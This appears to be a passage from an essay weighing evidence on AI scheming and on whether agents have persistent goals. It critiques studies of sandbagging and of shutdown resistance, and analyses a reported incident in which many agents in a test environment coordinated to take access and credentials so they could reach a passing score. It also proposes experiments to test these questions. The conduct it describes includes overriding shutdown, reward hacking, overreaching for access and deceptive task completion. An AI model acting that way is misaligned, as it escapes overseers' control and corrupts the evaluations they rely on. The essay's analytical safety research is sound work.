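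Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. Many claims depend on striking anecdotes, and many studies lack a proper comparison or a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers also describe the results in terms such as "pretending" and "willing". In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The simpler explanation is that the model followed instructions, though some took the result as a warning that models may hide their abilities.

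Experiments on shutdown have a similar problem. Researchers have told a model to finish a set of maths problems and then, partway through, told it to shut itself down. Sometimes it overrode the shutdown. Its behaviour resembled the coffee-fetching robot's, but the model had received two conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert, letting it learn that another is better, and seeing whether it wavers in the same way. If it does, the shutdown result may have more to do with conflicting instructions than with self-preservation.

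They also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly isn't a gangster, and nobody can tell from the performance how he will behave at home. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire from what a model does in a made-up scenario. The comparison is less reassuring once a model can act on the world, because an actor who really empties the theatre's safe while playing a burglar has still taken the money, whatever he believes about himself.

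The Hugging Face investigation avoids some of these criticisms. It concerned real actions that nobody had staged or asked for, and it drew on about 1,300 records instead of a few anecdotes, so in those respects it is much stronger than the studies Summerfield and colleagues had in mind. But it had no comparison group, and its conclusions about motives rely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. METR also writes of altruism and excitement, the kind of language Summerfield and colleagues warn against. The evidence that the agents worked towards a passing score is strong, because both their actions and their words fit it, but the evidence for subtler motives, such as wanting to help their "peers", is weaker.

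### Goals that last

The critics have a better argument than Searle's. To take control from people, a machine would presumably have to pursue one aim for months or years while its tasks and operators changed and people tried to stop it. Humans can do this partly because their wants return on their own, as hunger does. A machine whose goals come only from an instruction may have nothing to bring it back to those goals.

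Godfrey-Smith gives this some support when he says that a language model runs when someone prompts it, whereas a person's mind stays active between statements. Jaeger's account of goals, which traces them to an organism's need to maintain itself, also supports it. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* makes the general claim most directly, arguing that whether an AI wants anything matters for predicting what it will do. It is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who dismissed the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win with the remark "That's between you and your dictionary." It adds that much of their own argument makes sense only if machines come to have real intentions.

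This version of the objection avoids Searle's gap because it links wanting to behaviour, which also means evidence can count against it. If persistence and coherence require real wants, and programs have none, then agents should keep losing track of what they are doing, however capable they become. Their current failures on long tasks fit this prediction, but also fit the view that the technology is immature.

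The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the view that a machine must really want something to be dangerous. OpenAI called the main model involved a "highly-persistent internal model", so it seems developers can get persistence from training. The effort also didn't depend on any one agent lasting. As its own run was ending, the agent that had started the main message board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Written notes and a division of labour did some of what memory and desire do in a person. A company can pursue profit for a century in much the same way, although nobody works there for that long. A critic can reply that companies consist of people who want things, but nobody has shown that those wants can't be replaced by something else.

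The incident also partly supports the critics. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and sometimes got in each other's way. When most of them stopped running at once early on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, activity on the board fell sharply. Several had earlier risked or ended their own runs to get information for the rest, which a machine that valued its own survival above everything else would not do. They shared a small goal because many of them faced the same kind of impossible task, and as far as anyone knows, that goal did not extend beyond the test.

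A month before the incident, METR (2026) had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July attack was far larger than most people expected, and one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" on her personal blog, Planned Obsolescence. The attack still fits the pattern METR had described, since the agents sought access and credentials to get a passing score.

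### How to find out whether agents have lasting goals

If an agent's goal comes only from its task, the goal should end when the task does. Researchers could test this by letting agents gain extra access while working in a sealed test environment, then scoring the work, telling the agents it is finished, and giving them an unrelated job. If the agents gave up the access or ignored it, that would support the critics. If they kept it and used it for the same purpose in job after job, it would be hard to attribute that purpose to the instructions alone.

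The runs would have to be separate, with no shared notes, because otherwise an agent might be following what an earlier one had written. Researchers would also need to vary the roles and stories they gave the agents, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend. An aim would be more worrying if it appeared while the agent was sorting invoices, because one that appears only when the scenario resembles a thriller is probably part of the role the agent is playing.

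Evidence from inside the network would help to distinguish a state that really steers the agent from a pattern that only looks like one, as with the chess program that brought its queen out early. Researchers could try to find the activity that seems to represent a passing score and alter it. If that activity steers the agent, the agent should start working towards something else while remaining just as skilled. If altering it made no difference, or only made the agent worse at everything, they would have found the wrong activity.

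It also matters where the aims come from. METR has called for independent investigations into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Its own investigation didn't cover this, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Developers could train two otherwise identical models, one with impossible tasks and one without, and see whether only the first learns to target the scorer. If so, changing the tasks might remove the behaviour. If both models learn it, the cause would be more general, such as rewarding success without checking how the agent achieved it.
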